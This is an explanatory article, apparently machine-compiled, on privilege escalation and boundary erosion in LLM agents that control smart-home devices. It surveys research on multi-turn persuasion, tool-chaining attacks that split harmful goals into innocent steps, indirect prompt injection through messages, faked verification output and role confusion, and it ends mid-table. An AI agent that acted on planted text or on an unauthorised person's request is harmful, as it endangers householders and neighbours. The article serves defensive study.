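# Privilege escalation and gradual boundary erosion in LLM agents that control physical devices

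## What is privilege escalation when the assistant itself controls the devices?

In computer security, privilege escalation means getting a system to do something that one's own permissions do not cover. In the textbook case, someone with an ordinary account on a shared computer exploits a bug to gain an administrator's powers. Large language models that control physical equipment allow a version that needs no bug. An agent, or assistant, is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it requests, and in a home those actions may include unlocking the front door or heating the oven. The assistant has permission to do these things, but many of the people who talk to it, or whose messages it reads, do not.

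When an assistant controls devices, privilege escalation means that it takes an action beyond what the person asking is entitled to, or beyond what the user's task needs. This can happen through boundary erosion, the gradual weakening of a limit on the agent within one conversation or over weeks of use. The assistant may carry out an action on Friday that it would have refused on Monday, even though no one has broken into the system.

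### From a sentence to a turned bolt

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to operate a lock. Home Assistant, an open-source platform for running the devices in a home, describes the process in its developer documentation. The platform first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before producing its next output: instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions and, in some systems, retrieved memories. It also gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model can then write a reply for the user or produce a tool call, a structured request to run one named operation with given arguments, such as unlocking a particular door. Code outside the model checks the arguments against the tool's declared format and runs the operation. To turn a lock's bolt, the code sends a command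 to the device service, the part of the platform that communicates with the hardware. The result is added to the context, and the model may call another tool. Home Assistant's sample code allows up to ten such rounds per request.

The format check determines whether the call is well formed, not whether this person may open this door. The information needed to decide that may already be missing. With each call, Home Assistant passes a record of the request that contains the conversation agent in charge, a general context object, the language, the assistant's name and the device on which the user started the conversation. The record has no separate field for who was speaking. Unless something else identifies the person, the owner's request through the kitchen speaker can't be distinguished from a visitor's.

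Developers can write integrations that choose which tools to offer for each request, so an integration that controls locks could withhold its lock tools when the request comes from the guest room speaker. The model cannot usefully call a tool that the platform has not made available.

### One house, four kinds of people

Suppose a house with an owner, a sixteen-year-old, an overnight guest and an outside sender, meaning anyone who can get a text message or a calendar invitation in front of the assistant without ever speaking to it. The house has six connected devices. The owner has settled on these rules for what each person may do through the assistant:

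| Action | Owner | Teenager | Overnight guest | Outside sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a lamp in a shared room | Yes | Yes | While in the house | No |
| Set the thermostat | Yes | Within the owner's range | Within the owner's range, while in the house | No |
| Watch the indoor camera | Yes | No | No | No |
| Start the oven | Yes | While at home | If the owner approves each time | No |
| Unlock the front door | Yes | To let themselves in | If the owner approves each time | No |
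| Silence the smoke alarm | Briefly; never disable it | No | No | No |

The rules for lamps, cameras and doors resemble the preferences reported by 425 participants in the United States whom He, Golla and colleagues (2018) surveyed for *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*. Each participant considered one of 22 actions and said whether a spouse, a teenager, a younger child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should be able to perform it always, sometimes or never. Averaged over all the actions, 93.5% would always allow a spouse, 18.1% a visiting relative, 10.3% a babysitter and 0.7% a neighbour. Answers also differed sharply between actions on the same device. Averaged over the six relationships, 32.5% of the participants asked about playing music on a voice assistant would never allow it, compared with 59.7% of those asked about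 ordering goods with one. The researchers used these answers to draw up default rules, including that anyone at home may adjust the lights and that visitors may never operate locks, doors or cameras.

That is decent evidence about people's general preferences, but 425 people spread over 22 actions gives only about nineteen answers per action, so the evidence for any single cell of the table is thin. The situations were also hypothetical, and none of the actions involved an oven or a smoke alarm.

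The rows run from least to most serious, judged by how much harm a wrong action can do, how easily it can be undone, and whether it affects people outside the conversation. A lamp is the least serious on all three. A wrong thermostat setting does damage more slowly, but it can lead to burst pipes in an empty house during a hard frost. A camera injures nobody, but a viewer can't unsee the picture, and the person in it probably didn't know that anyone was asking for it. An oven that starts in an empty kitchen is easy to switch off if someone notices, but it can burn the neighbours' home as well as the owner's. A door can be locked again in a second, but a stranger may already be inside. The smoke alarm comes last because nobody would notice it was disabled until there was a fire, when it would fail to warn everyone asleep in the building. The order of the middle rows is debatable, particularly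 whether the camera belongs above the oven.

Effects on outsiders belong in the ranking. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) lists five harmful uses of a smart-home assistant, whose victims are a neighbour, a former partner, a tenant, a household guest and anyone relying on a carbon monoxide detector that somebody has turned off. These people can seldom object while the assistant is deciding. Duration also matters. As He and colleagues point out, a babysitter who sets a rule to unlock the door whenever somebody rings affects a house's security far more than one who unlocks it from inside.

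### Borrowed authority

The owner's table has no effect until software applies it, and the usual way of connecting an assistant to a home gives software little to apply it to. In Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, a guide to connecting apps such as ChatGPT or Claude to the home, setup begins with one login, which must be an administrator's. By default, the app can then use every set of tools, including one that can perform any action in the home. Requiring an administrator's login stops guests from connecting their own apps, but a guest who picks up the owner's tablet and talks to the connected app still gets the owner's access, because every tool call from that app carries the owner's credential, the proof of identity that the device service accepts.

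So every speaker acts with the owner's authority, and so does anyone who writes text the assistant reads. If the outside sender's message says the door should be open at six, it enters the context with everything else, and if the model acts on it, the resulting call looks like any other. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text written to make a model follow its author's instructions, and they call it indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as a message. Voice control had a cruder version of this problem before language models. He and colleagues recount that a Burger King television commercial set off Google Home speakers in viewers' living rooms, and they already imagined a burglar asking through a cracked window for the front door to be opened.

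*Enabling Multi-User Controls in Smart Home Devices*, a 2017 workshop paper, described most products as giving a household member either complete access or none. Manufacturers know about this, and some do better.

A device typically belonged to one relative's account, although the whole family used it. In 2019, *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) still described technology that sometimes lacked basic access control. Google now distinguishes administrators from members and gives children's accounts fewer powers, but these roles only help once a speaker's voice has been matched to an account. Google warns owners that anyone in the home, including guests, may be able to use connected devices, and that voice recognition can mistake one person for another. Other measures do not depend on recognising the speaker. Homey's *Enable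 PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* explains how to require a spoken code before a lock opens. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* has owners choose which devices its voice assistant can reach, so that nobody opens a garage door by accident.

Computer scientists call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

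The compiler had the right to touch that file but no reason to, and the user had no right to touch it. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler carried authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program with high privilege that someone with less privilege induces to use that privilege on their behalf. Hardy also noticed that the code had been correct when it was written and "became wrong" when somebody added the permission. The same can happen to an assistant that has spent a year answering questions about recipes. If someone connects it to the front-door lock and changes nothing else, every route by which text reaches the model becomes a possible way to operate the lock.

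His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a thing and authorises its use. The compiler would have written the debugging output with the token the user gave it, and a user without a token for the billing file could not have given it one. This remedy rests on the principle of least privilege, under which each party gets only the permissions its task needs. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Agents with broad or long-lived permissions violate it, and manipulating them now produces wrong actions instead of only wrong text.

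Privilege escalation is vertical when a guest gains a power reserved for the owner, such as unlocking the door without being asked. It is horizontal when someone gains access to something that belongs to a person with similar privileges, as when a child plays with the lights in a sibling's bedroom.

### What exactly counts as escalation?

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, offer a formal definition. A user issues a query q. The agent responds with a series of actions, each of them a tool call with its arguments or a message to another agent, until it has nothing further to do. Let T_q be the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil the query. The agent has escalated if at any point it produces an action τ with

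τ ∉ T_q.

If the owner asks to hear the messages that guests have left, T_q includes only reading the messages, not opening the front door. The arguments matter as much as the operation. In one of Ji and colleagues' tests, the owner asked the assistant to grant door access to a daughter, whose identifier was in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message to substitute a different identifier. The assistant performed the two operations the owner wanted, reading the message and granting access, but it granted access to the wrong person.

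Ji and colleagues call T_q oracle-defined, meaning that only an imagined source of perfect answers could supply it, and they concede that real systems often lack it in advance. An owner who says "get the house ready for my parents" might mean the lamp, the thermostat or the door. Some requests have several adequate solutions and no single smallest one. Under a strict reading of the definition, checking the thermostat unnecessarily also counts as privilege escalation, although Ji and colleagues study only escalation that an adversary provokes. Any working defence, including their own permission system, SEAgent, has to replace the oracle with an approximation.

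A harder problem is that the definition ignores who is asking. Suppose the guest says "open the front door". Opening the door is the minimal set of actions that fulfils this query, so it lies inside T_q and isn't escalation under the definition, even though it is not permitted under the owner's table. Ji and colleagues do count malicious users among the threats, but they deal with them by keeping each user's history and context separate, which helps only once the system knows which user is speaking.

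Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, keep the two matters apart. They require that the task be permissible, that each action serve it, that instructions come from authenticated sources and that data flow only where permissions allow. For the confused deputy they give a separate condition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (guest, lamp) ∈ R means that the guest may use the lamp. The agent is a confused deputy when it acts on a request for which

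(user, target) ∉ R although (agent, target) ∈ R.

This test catches the guest at the front door, but it misses the case where the owner asks for the lamp and the assistant also operates the oven, because the owner is allowed to use both devices. The test against T_q catches that case, so a household needs both tests.

Even a careful formalism can blur them. Siu and colleagues describe a shopping agent that reads a recipe page specifying which payment card to use. They argue that paying serves the task, but that the choice of card should not have come from the page. Yet in their combined formula, any action that serves the task satisfies the condition on sources, so the recipe page passes it and only the condition on data flows can rule out the payment. The exception for actions that serve the task has a good reason, since a user who says "follow this recipe" does want the oven set to the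 temperature on the page.

### How limits wear away

Both definitions judge one action at a time against fixed permissions, but permissions in a real house change. According to Home Assistant, Claude asks before it uses one of the home's tools unless the user chooses to always allow it. That choice creates a standing permission, an approval that also applies to later requests, including other people's. SEAgent has a similar button, which Ji and colleagues describe as granting a permanent exception. Other permissions expand without further approval. A member of a Google home who receives access to settings can also control devices that the owner adds later, and Home Assistant's default connection includes tool sets added after the owner approved it. An owner who approved access when the only devices were lamps may find months later that the approval also covers a lock.

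Experiments with research agents show how useful work keeps creating reasons to give agents broader access. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) chose a broader interface over Home Assistant's restricted one for language models, which excludes administrative tasks. They had a sensible reason, which was to let their agents repair failed automations and recover from outages.

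Untrusted text can gain authority without any change in permissions. Agent software commonly ranks what the model reads, with the developer's instructions at the top, the user's requests below them and tool results at the bottom. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how text can move up this ranking. An agent reads an attacker's text as a tool result, and the text induces it to do something routine, such as delegating a task, storing a goal or scheduling a job. The software then puts that text into a fresh context, where it ranks as a user's request or even a system instruction. The main demonstrations involve coding agents. In the house, the equivalent would be a message from the outside sender that the assistant saves as a reminder on Sunday and reads on Tuesday as something the owner apparently wants.

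Refusals can also weaken within a single conversation, with no new permission and no outside text at all. The teenager asks for the indoor camera, hears no, and keeps talking. Siu and colleagues write the agent's next action as a draw from a distribution that depends on the user's prompt, on everything the agent has done and observed so far, and on its memory:

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t).

Here p is the prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record up to the previous step, and M_t is the memory. The record includes the teenager's replies and the assistant's answers to them. By the tenth exchange, neither the model nor the camera's owner has changed, but the teenager has written much of the text on which the next decision depends.

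## Can many small requests obtain what one direct request would not?

Often they can. In several recent tests, agents carried out a harmful action more often when the request was spread over a sequence of messages than when it was made in one. The size of the difference varies enormously between studies, and in one study a longer conversation made agents safer. The results disagree partly because studies group three mechanisms under the name "multi-turn pressure". A turn is one message from the user and whatever the agent does in response. The first mechanism is that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said or done. The second is that it tends to judge each request alone, without considering where the requests are heading. The third is that device changes that are harmless one by one can add up to a harmful result, even if the model judges every request correctly.

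### Staying consistent

The teenager who wants to see through the indoor camera could first ask whether it is online, then whether it has detected movement, in which room, and how many people are there. When the teenager asks for the picture, the context already holds four answers in which the assistant helped with the camera. A language model produces text that fits what precedes it, so these answers make it more likely to help again. In 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published Crescendo, an attack that *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes as gradually steering a harmless conversation toward harmful output.

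Crescendo targeted what a model writes, while *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that act, using 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. In one group of tests, an attacking model played the user and had up to seven turns to talk the agent into a harmful task. The attack success rate, or the share of attempts that produced the attacker's intended action, was 27.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 59.8% for GPT-5.1 and 78.1% for Qwen-3. An attacker can therefore talk agents into harmful tasks, but it is less clear whether consistency is the reason, since the attacking model also invented personas and stories and revised its approach after each reply.

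*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* tests consistency more directly by placing up to twenty ordinary tasks before a harmful request. In one variation, the researchers replaced the agent's answers to the ordinary tasks with short agreeable sentences. If a record of agreeing were enough to produce more agreeing, the models should have accepted more of the harmful requests, but Llama-3.1-8B accepted fewer. It behaved safely in 5.3% of cases with no history, 57.8% when the history held its own real work, and 90.5% after twenty tasks with the agreeable answers.

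Some of that gain in safety is spurious because the model was using its tools less overall. After twenty tasks answered with words alone, it also used them less for legitimate work, and its score on a separate set of ordinary tool-use tasks fell from 78% to 50%. Even so, the result counts against the simplest version of the consistency explanation, since agreeing to control the lamps does not seem to commit an assistant to controlling the oven. If consistency is the cause, it probably operates within one line of requests, as with the camera.

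### Judging each step alone

An agent can also fail because the latest request looks harmless on its own. Suppose the overnight guest asks when the owner will be back, then whether the teenager is in, and then has the assistant switch off the hall lamp. The owner's rules allow the guest to switch that lamp, but the request looks different when considered with the two earlier questions. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) makes the more general point that harmful intent may become apparent only when one considers earlier requests and tool executions together.

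Jiang and colleagues tested this separately from persuasion. In their tool-chaining attacks, the attacking model broke a harmful task into tool calls that looked innocent individually and asked for them in turn, without ever arguing for the task itself. These attacks succeeded 73.3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 27.2% for persuasion, and 94.6% of the time against GPT-5.1, compared with 59.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because chaining had up to twenty turns and persuasion only seven.

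A safety reminder in the agent's instructions reduced persuasion more than chaining, which is better evidence that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. The reminder cut persuasion's success rate from 27.2% to 6.9% on Claude and from 59.8% to 20.7% on GPT-5.1. Chaining's success rate fell only from 73.3% to 57.9% on Claude and from 94.6% to 75.7% on GPT-5.1, because telling a model to refuse harmful requests does little when no single request looks harmful.

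Software that checks tool calls one at a time has the same weakness. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares two defences on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks on tool-using agents. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 84% of the time on average. ToolShield, which keeps general safety guidance about each tool in the context throughout, reduced this to 55%. The paper's own method, DART, intervenes only when the conversation drifts toward something unsafe, and then points out which earlier material contributed. It reduced the success rate to 25% and did better than ToolShield on all six models, but ordinary usefulness was somewhat lower (85% against 91%). Attention to the whole sequence evidently helps, but a defence that fails against one attack in four still offers weak protection.

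### Permitted changes that leave the house open

Under the owner's rules, the teenager may unlock the front door to let themselves in, but may not have the assistant leave the house unlocked and empty for the evening. Suppose the teenager comes home at six and asks the assistant to unlock the door. Ten minutes later, the teenager has it switch off the lamps and turn down the heating, then goes out through the back. The house is now dark, empty and unlocked. Every request was within the rules, and the teenager may have meant no harm, but a friend who knew the door was unlocked could walk in.

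The owner's rules check a condition when a request is made, such as whether the teenager is arriving, but the danger comes from a state that lasts long afterwards. The oven has the same problem, since the teenager may start it while at home and then leave. A more attentive model would only partly help, because no conversation would contain the whole sequence if the teenager unlocked the door through a phone app and switched off the lamps at the wall. Rules that look at combinations of actions can cover such cases if somebody thinks of the combinations.

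*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this mechanism. In its opening example, a user has the agent compress an important document into an archive, delete the original as a duplicate, and then delete all archives to save space, which destroys the only copy.

Their software generated 483 such cases in simulated settings that included banking, travel and office work. A model planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last was harmful. Another component ran the chain to confirm that it worked, and a third wrote innocent-sounding requests that led to the early calls. An attacking model then had up to three turns to get the tested agent to perform the final action.

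Li and colleagues tried this on eight models, including GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B, two Llama models and three from Mistral. The average attack success rate was 80.0% after one attacking turn and 91.2% after three. After three turns, the rate was above 90% for seven of the models and 77.8% for the eighth, Magistral-Small, which the researchers think sometimes wasn't capable enough to complete the task. A judging model rated fewer than 2% of the attacking messages as looking harmful, and the agents seldom detected the intent and refused.

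A large qualification is that the agents under test never performed the early steps. Li and colleagues wrote those steps into the conversation, so each agent received a record in which it appeared to have already cooperated. They argue that this is realistic because an attacker could forge such a record using a stolen account or software that accepts old message logs. That may be true of some office systems, but a guest who can only talk to the kitchen speaker would have to get the agent to perform each step. The attackers in the tests also knew the available tools and data in detail.

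When Li and colleagues moved their tests to real file-handling and browser software, where the attacker had to discover what was there, the success rate fell to 35.5%. An attacker who improvised without a prepared chain succeeded 12.5% of the time. The comparison covers 32 tasks and one model, GPT-4.1, so these rates represent roughly eleven successes and four. The 35.5% rate is still high, and it is probably closer than 91% to the risk a household should worry about.

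They also tested a defence, a standing instruction that tells the agent to list everyone an action might affect and weigh harms against benefits in light of the whole conversation. With GPT-4.1, this reduced the attack success rate on the first attacking turn from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third turn the rate had risen to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without any defence and 78.1% with ToolShield.

Giving the attacking model the exact wording of the defence lowered its success rate after three turns to 79.5%. When Li and colleagues compared the conversations, they found that the informed attacker tried to argue its way around the defence instead of relying on a natural-looking sequence, which made the attack easier for the agent to notice. This suggests that the attack works because of the sequence rather than clever wording.

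### One message against several

To test whether the small requests were necessary, Li and colleagues took 390 of their cases and compared the full chain with a single message that pursued the same final goal with no history. The single message succeeded 72.8% of the time, and the full chain 95.1%. The chain therefore added about 22 percentage points, but a single request was enough in most cases.

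The agents explicitly refused in only 0.5% of cases under either condition, so the chain's advantage can't have come mainly from avoiding refusals. Part of the advantage may be practical, since a request to clear out the archives destroys nothing important unless someone has first moved the document there.

Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison for indirect prompt injection. The one-shot attack used a single planted message with instructions to carry out the harmful task. The longer attack spread its instructions over up to five turns, using plausible intermediate steps to link the user's task to the harmful one.

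| Agent | One planted message | Planted text over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The result for GPT-5.1 matters most to anyone who chooses a model by its score on single-message tests, because the attack success rate rose from one in fifty to one in five. Gemini's rate hardly changed. Claude resisted both attacks completely, but the same model failed against most of the tool-chaining attacks, so resisting one kind of sequence does not guarantee that a model will resist another.

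More turns do not always help the attacker. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one agent to manipulate another and compared single-message attacks with attacks of up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the best success rates were close, at 73.1% for a single message and 77.4% for up to three turns. The single-message attacker was allowed a longer message but settled on a short one.

The evidence that casts the most doubt on the advantage of many small requests comes from attacks that people wrote. For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attempts from a public contest with prize money, in which participants tried to make a banking agent send money to someone it shouldn't. He replayed each attempt to 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, once with only the participant's last message and once with the whole sequence. His company makes the authorisation software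 that the paper also evaluates, but the figures here are for the models without it.

At the three levels of the contest where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, the last message alone produced 10 forbidden payments in 39,324 runs, while the full sequences produced 130 in 37,518. This difference is weaker evidence for an effect of conversation than it appears, because 111 of the 130 payments came from 103 attempts in which participants had included text faked to look like the output of the bank's own recipient check, so the model took the recipient as verified. Without those attempts, the full sequences produced 19 forbidden payments and the last message alone produced 9.

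Emotional manipulation never succeeded in either its single-turn or multi-turn form, in more than a thousand runs of each. Uchibeke takes this as a warning that a few similar attacks can largely determine the average for multi-turn pressure, which seems right.

His figures are far lower than those of Jiang and colleagues, but they don't show that pressure has stopped working on newer models. Participants wrote the replayed messages in answer to one particular agent, and the messages stay the same even when a different model replies differently. We therefore learn little from the replays about how the same people would have done against the newer models in a live conversation. Jiang's attacker adjusted to every reply, as a persistent teenager would. The contest also had a simple rule, a short list of approved recipients, whereas "let themselves in" takes some judgement to apply.

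### When a longer conversation makes the agent safer

The cold-start study seems to contradict much of this. The researchers wrote 400 harmful requests across 16 simulated environments, including a smart home with tools to set schedules, view cameras and unlock a door. Before each harmful request, the agent completed zero to twenty ordinary tasks, such as switching on the living room lights. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether the agent had done, or tried to do, something harmful. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent behaved safely, averaged over three runs.

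| Model | No earlier tasks | After 1 | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

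All seven models improved, though not at every step. Gemma-4-26B, for instance, fell from 87.7% after one task to 85.8% after three. Twenty ordinary tasks also raised safe behaviour on two existing sets of harmful tasks, by 23 and 8 points on average.

It is uncertain why ordinary work has this effect. The researchers suggest that it activates an "agent persona" that the opening instructions alone do not bring out. They found that the users' requests mattered more than the agent's replies. Adding only the requests to an otherwise empty history improved safety by 17 points on average, and adding only the replies improved it by 8.

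The choice of models explains little of the apparent conflict between these findings. The cold-start study used only open-weight models, which anyone can download, but Llama-3.3-70B appears in both studies. It became much safer after ordinary tasks, yet 94.0% of STAC's attacks on it succeeded after three turns.

The final request is probably a more important difference between the two studies than the intent behind the earlier steps, since STAC's early steps were also designed to look innocent. In the cold-start study, the final request was openly harmful and arrived all at once, for example to disable a smart home's carbon monoxide detectors. STAC's final request looked like routine housekeeping. If an agent has become more cautious only about requests it recognises as harmful, that caution does little to protect it from one it doesn't recognise. On this explanation, both results could hold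 for the same model. A proper test would run STAC's chains after ten ordinary tasks, which neither study did.

The cold-start result applies only partly to the example household, even though the study used a smart-home environment, because the requests it tested were harmful no matter who made them. Opening the front door is acceptable when the owner asks, so the assistant has to notice when the speaker is a guest. The study offers no evidence that handling twenty lamp requests first would make a model better at this. The researchers recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users reach it. This takes little effort and may well reduce openly harmful actions, but it would not make the owner's table of permissions any easier to apply.

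### Erosion or just another try?

Somebody who asks often enough may succeed without wearing anything down. Suppose that each attempt to get the door open has a 1% chance of working, and that attempts are independent. With p for the chance per attempt and n for the number of attempts, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of fifty works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A teenager who tries seven times a day makes fifty attempts in about a week. The limit does not erode during that week, since the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to work than the first.

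Erosion means that the chance itself goes up. Let h_k be the chance that attempt k works after all the earlier ones have failed. Then

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_n).

If h starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, it is still below 6% at the fiftieth, but the chance of at least one success over the fifty attempts is about 83%. Erosion too slight to notice from one day to the next therefore more than doubles the risk compared with h staying at 1%.

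Jiang and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded more often when they allowed more turns. Planted text, for example, succeeded about 80% of the time against GPT-4o at five turns. The increase could come from gradual erosion or from the attacker having more tries. To isolate erosion, a tester would have to make the same number of attempts in fresh conversations as in one continuing conversation and compare the results.

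Real attempts are not independent, so repeated attempts can succeed more or less often than independence would predict. One reason is that the same factors can affect every attempt. If a 1% success rate means that one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do, then repeating a single randomly chosen wording fifty times leaves the chance at 1%. Li and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 show a similar pattern, in which whatever made a case hard on the first turn mostly made it hard on later ones. The first attacking turn succeeded in 87.4% of cases. Independent attempts would have reached 98.4% by the second turn and 99.8% by the third, but the measured figures were 92.5% and 93.4%. In a small pilot with up to ten turns, success levelled off after three.

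But people also learn from their attempts, and someone who finds a wording that works will use it again and may pass it on. In Uchibeke's contest, the 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 of 790 sessions, and a single session produced 67 of them. An average chance of success per attempt describes the participants poorly, because most failed and a few had found a method.

Finally, earlier attempts remain on record within a conversation. The tendency toward consistency that may help the teenager after four helpful answers could work against them after four refusals, so a persistent person would do better to start a new conversation. Doing so removes the refusals and, if the cold-start finding holds for the household's model, returns the assistant to the point where it is least cautious. A cap on failed attempts would therefore have to count across conversations, and the system would need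 to know who is speaking to apply it fairly.

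## Why does an assistant mistake someone else's words for its owner's?

A cap on failed attempts and almost every cell in the owner's table depend on knowing who is asking. An assistant can mistake text it was only supposed to read for a request, mistake one person for another, or accept someone's claim to a role, such as landlord, without proof. These errors have different causes, so a model that never confused a message with a request would still open the door for a guest if the software presented the guest's words as the owner's.

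### One sequence with labels in it

A language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Agent software separates instructions, user turns and tool results with role markers, special tokens that show where each block starts and ends and what kind of source it came from. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows the format that Llama 3 models use. One marker opens the whole text. Each block then starts with the word "system" or "user" between two markers, followed by the content and a closing marker.

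The markers that label user messages and tool results are part of the input like everything else, and no code inside the model stops it from acting on a sentence in a tool result. The model has to have learned from examples to act on a sentence that follows a user marker but only report the same sentence when it follows a tool result marker. The user marker also doesn't identify which user is speaking, which matters in a shared house.

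### Markers, style and position

Training a model to rank the developer above the user may only teach it to recognise suspicious phrases, rather than to read the markers that show who is speaking. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on examples of this ranking, then gave it a set of constraints and a sentence telling it to ignore them. They put the sentence sometimes in the user's block and sometimes in the developer's, though only the developer has the authority to lift the constraints. Before the extra training, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the developer. Afterwards, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%, so the model paid less attention to the source than it had before.

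In a second experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text was always material to work on. The model improved, but its answers stayed largely the same when the contents of the two blocks were swapped. It had learned to treat certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. In one test, which resembles a door lock, an attacker tries to talk a simulated password check into granting access. The check held in 4% of cases before training, 33% after it, and 72% once the training data included swapped examples.

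The position of an instruction also mattered. In another password test, the trained model's accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when a few general sentences about being a helpful assistant came before the instruction to check the password. A developer who put a paragraph on tone before the rule about the door would have weakened the rule in that model, even with the rule's wording unchanged.

Those are small models by current standards. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined four newer ones of 20 to 120 billion parameters. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. Because only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only what markers do to the model. For a token t with internal state h_t, the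 score for the user role is

U(t) = P(user | h_t).

They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside tool-result markers. U stayed between 76% and 88% on average across the four models, when it should have dropped close to zero if the markers determined how the model represents text. The score for the tool role never passed 20%.

This is strong evidence that markers and style shift the model's internal state in the same direction and that style has the larger effect. The model may still keep another trace of the marker that the classifier cannot detect. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B separates instruction text from user text best at its eighth layer, and that the separation shrinks from there towards the output. That result is consistent with the evidence above, although the two kinds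 of text differ in wording as well as in source.

More persuasively, the scores predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to send away a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the surrounding text in 212 ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command scored lowest as user text and 70% where it scored highest. Simply declaring that the text came from the user was very effective. Variants that did this made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5% by score.

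Some other feature of the wording could explain this correlation, so their experiment on style is stronger evidence. They inserted text that imitated a model's own private reasoning and argued for a harmful request. This succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% when another model rephrased the same arguments without that style. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

If the markers are too faint, developers can try to mark every token. Wang and colleagues shift the position numbers of the user's text, and *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representation of each data token. Both require changes to the model, which a household can't make.

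### A message read aloud

Suppose the owner asks to hear the day's messages, and the outside sender has imitated the owner's usual writing style in the message about opening the door at six. The software has correctly labelled the message as a tool result, so the assistant should read it aloud and leave the door alone. If the assistant schedules the unlocking instead, it has made an error called role confusion, which means treating text from one source as if it came from another with more authority. The experiments on hidden commands measured this error.

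An assistant may be more likely to mistake someone else's words for its owner's when they come with a familiar name. In a test of workplace agents, *ClawSafety* (2026) planted instructions in material from apparent colleagues and counted how many of 40 secrets the agent gave away. The agent leaked all 40 when the workspace named the colleagues and 19 when job titles replaced the names. The sample was only eight cases, but the planted instructions were the same in both versions. A household assistant knows the names of everyone in the family, and a sender can sign a message with any of them.

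A message can also mislead an assistant without impersonating anyone. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) treats prompt injection as a problem of judging which actions are appropriate in context, and tests emails written to make an unauthorised reply seem appropriate. It also reports that agents treat separate permissions as one when a message involves several transfers of information. An owner who tells the assistant to answer a plumber's question about parking hasn't approved sharing the door code, even if the plumber's message asks for both.

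### A guest on the owner's session

When an overnight guest uses the owner's tablet to ask the assistant to open the front door, the request is correctly marked as coming from a user. The model reads that marker correctly, but the marker doesn't identify which user is asking, and better training on role markers would not change that.

Software can add the sender's name to each request. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models use such names. The models' interfaces had no separate roles for different people, so the researchers put requests from several named people into a single user block. In one scenario, the model had to guard confidential office information that only some of the people were allowed to see, while others falsely claimed authorisation or tried role-play. The table gives scores out of 100 for a few of the models.

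| Model | Withheld restricted information | Served authorised requests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
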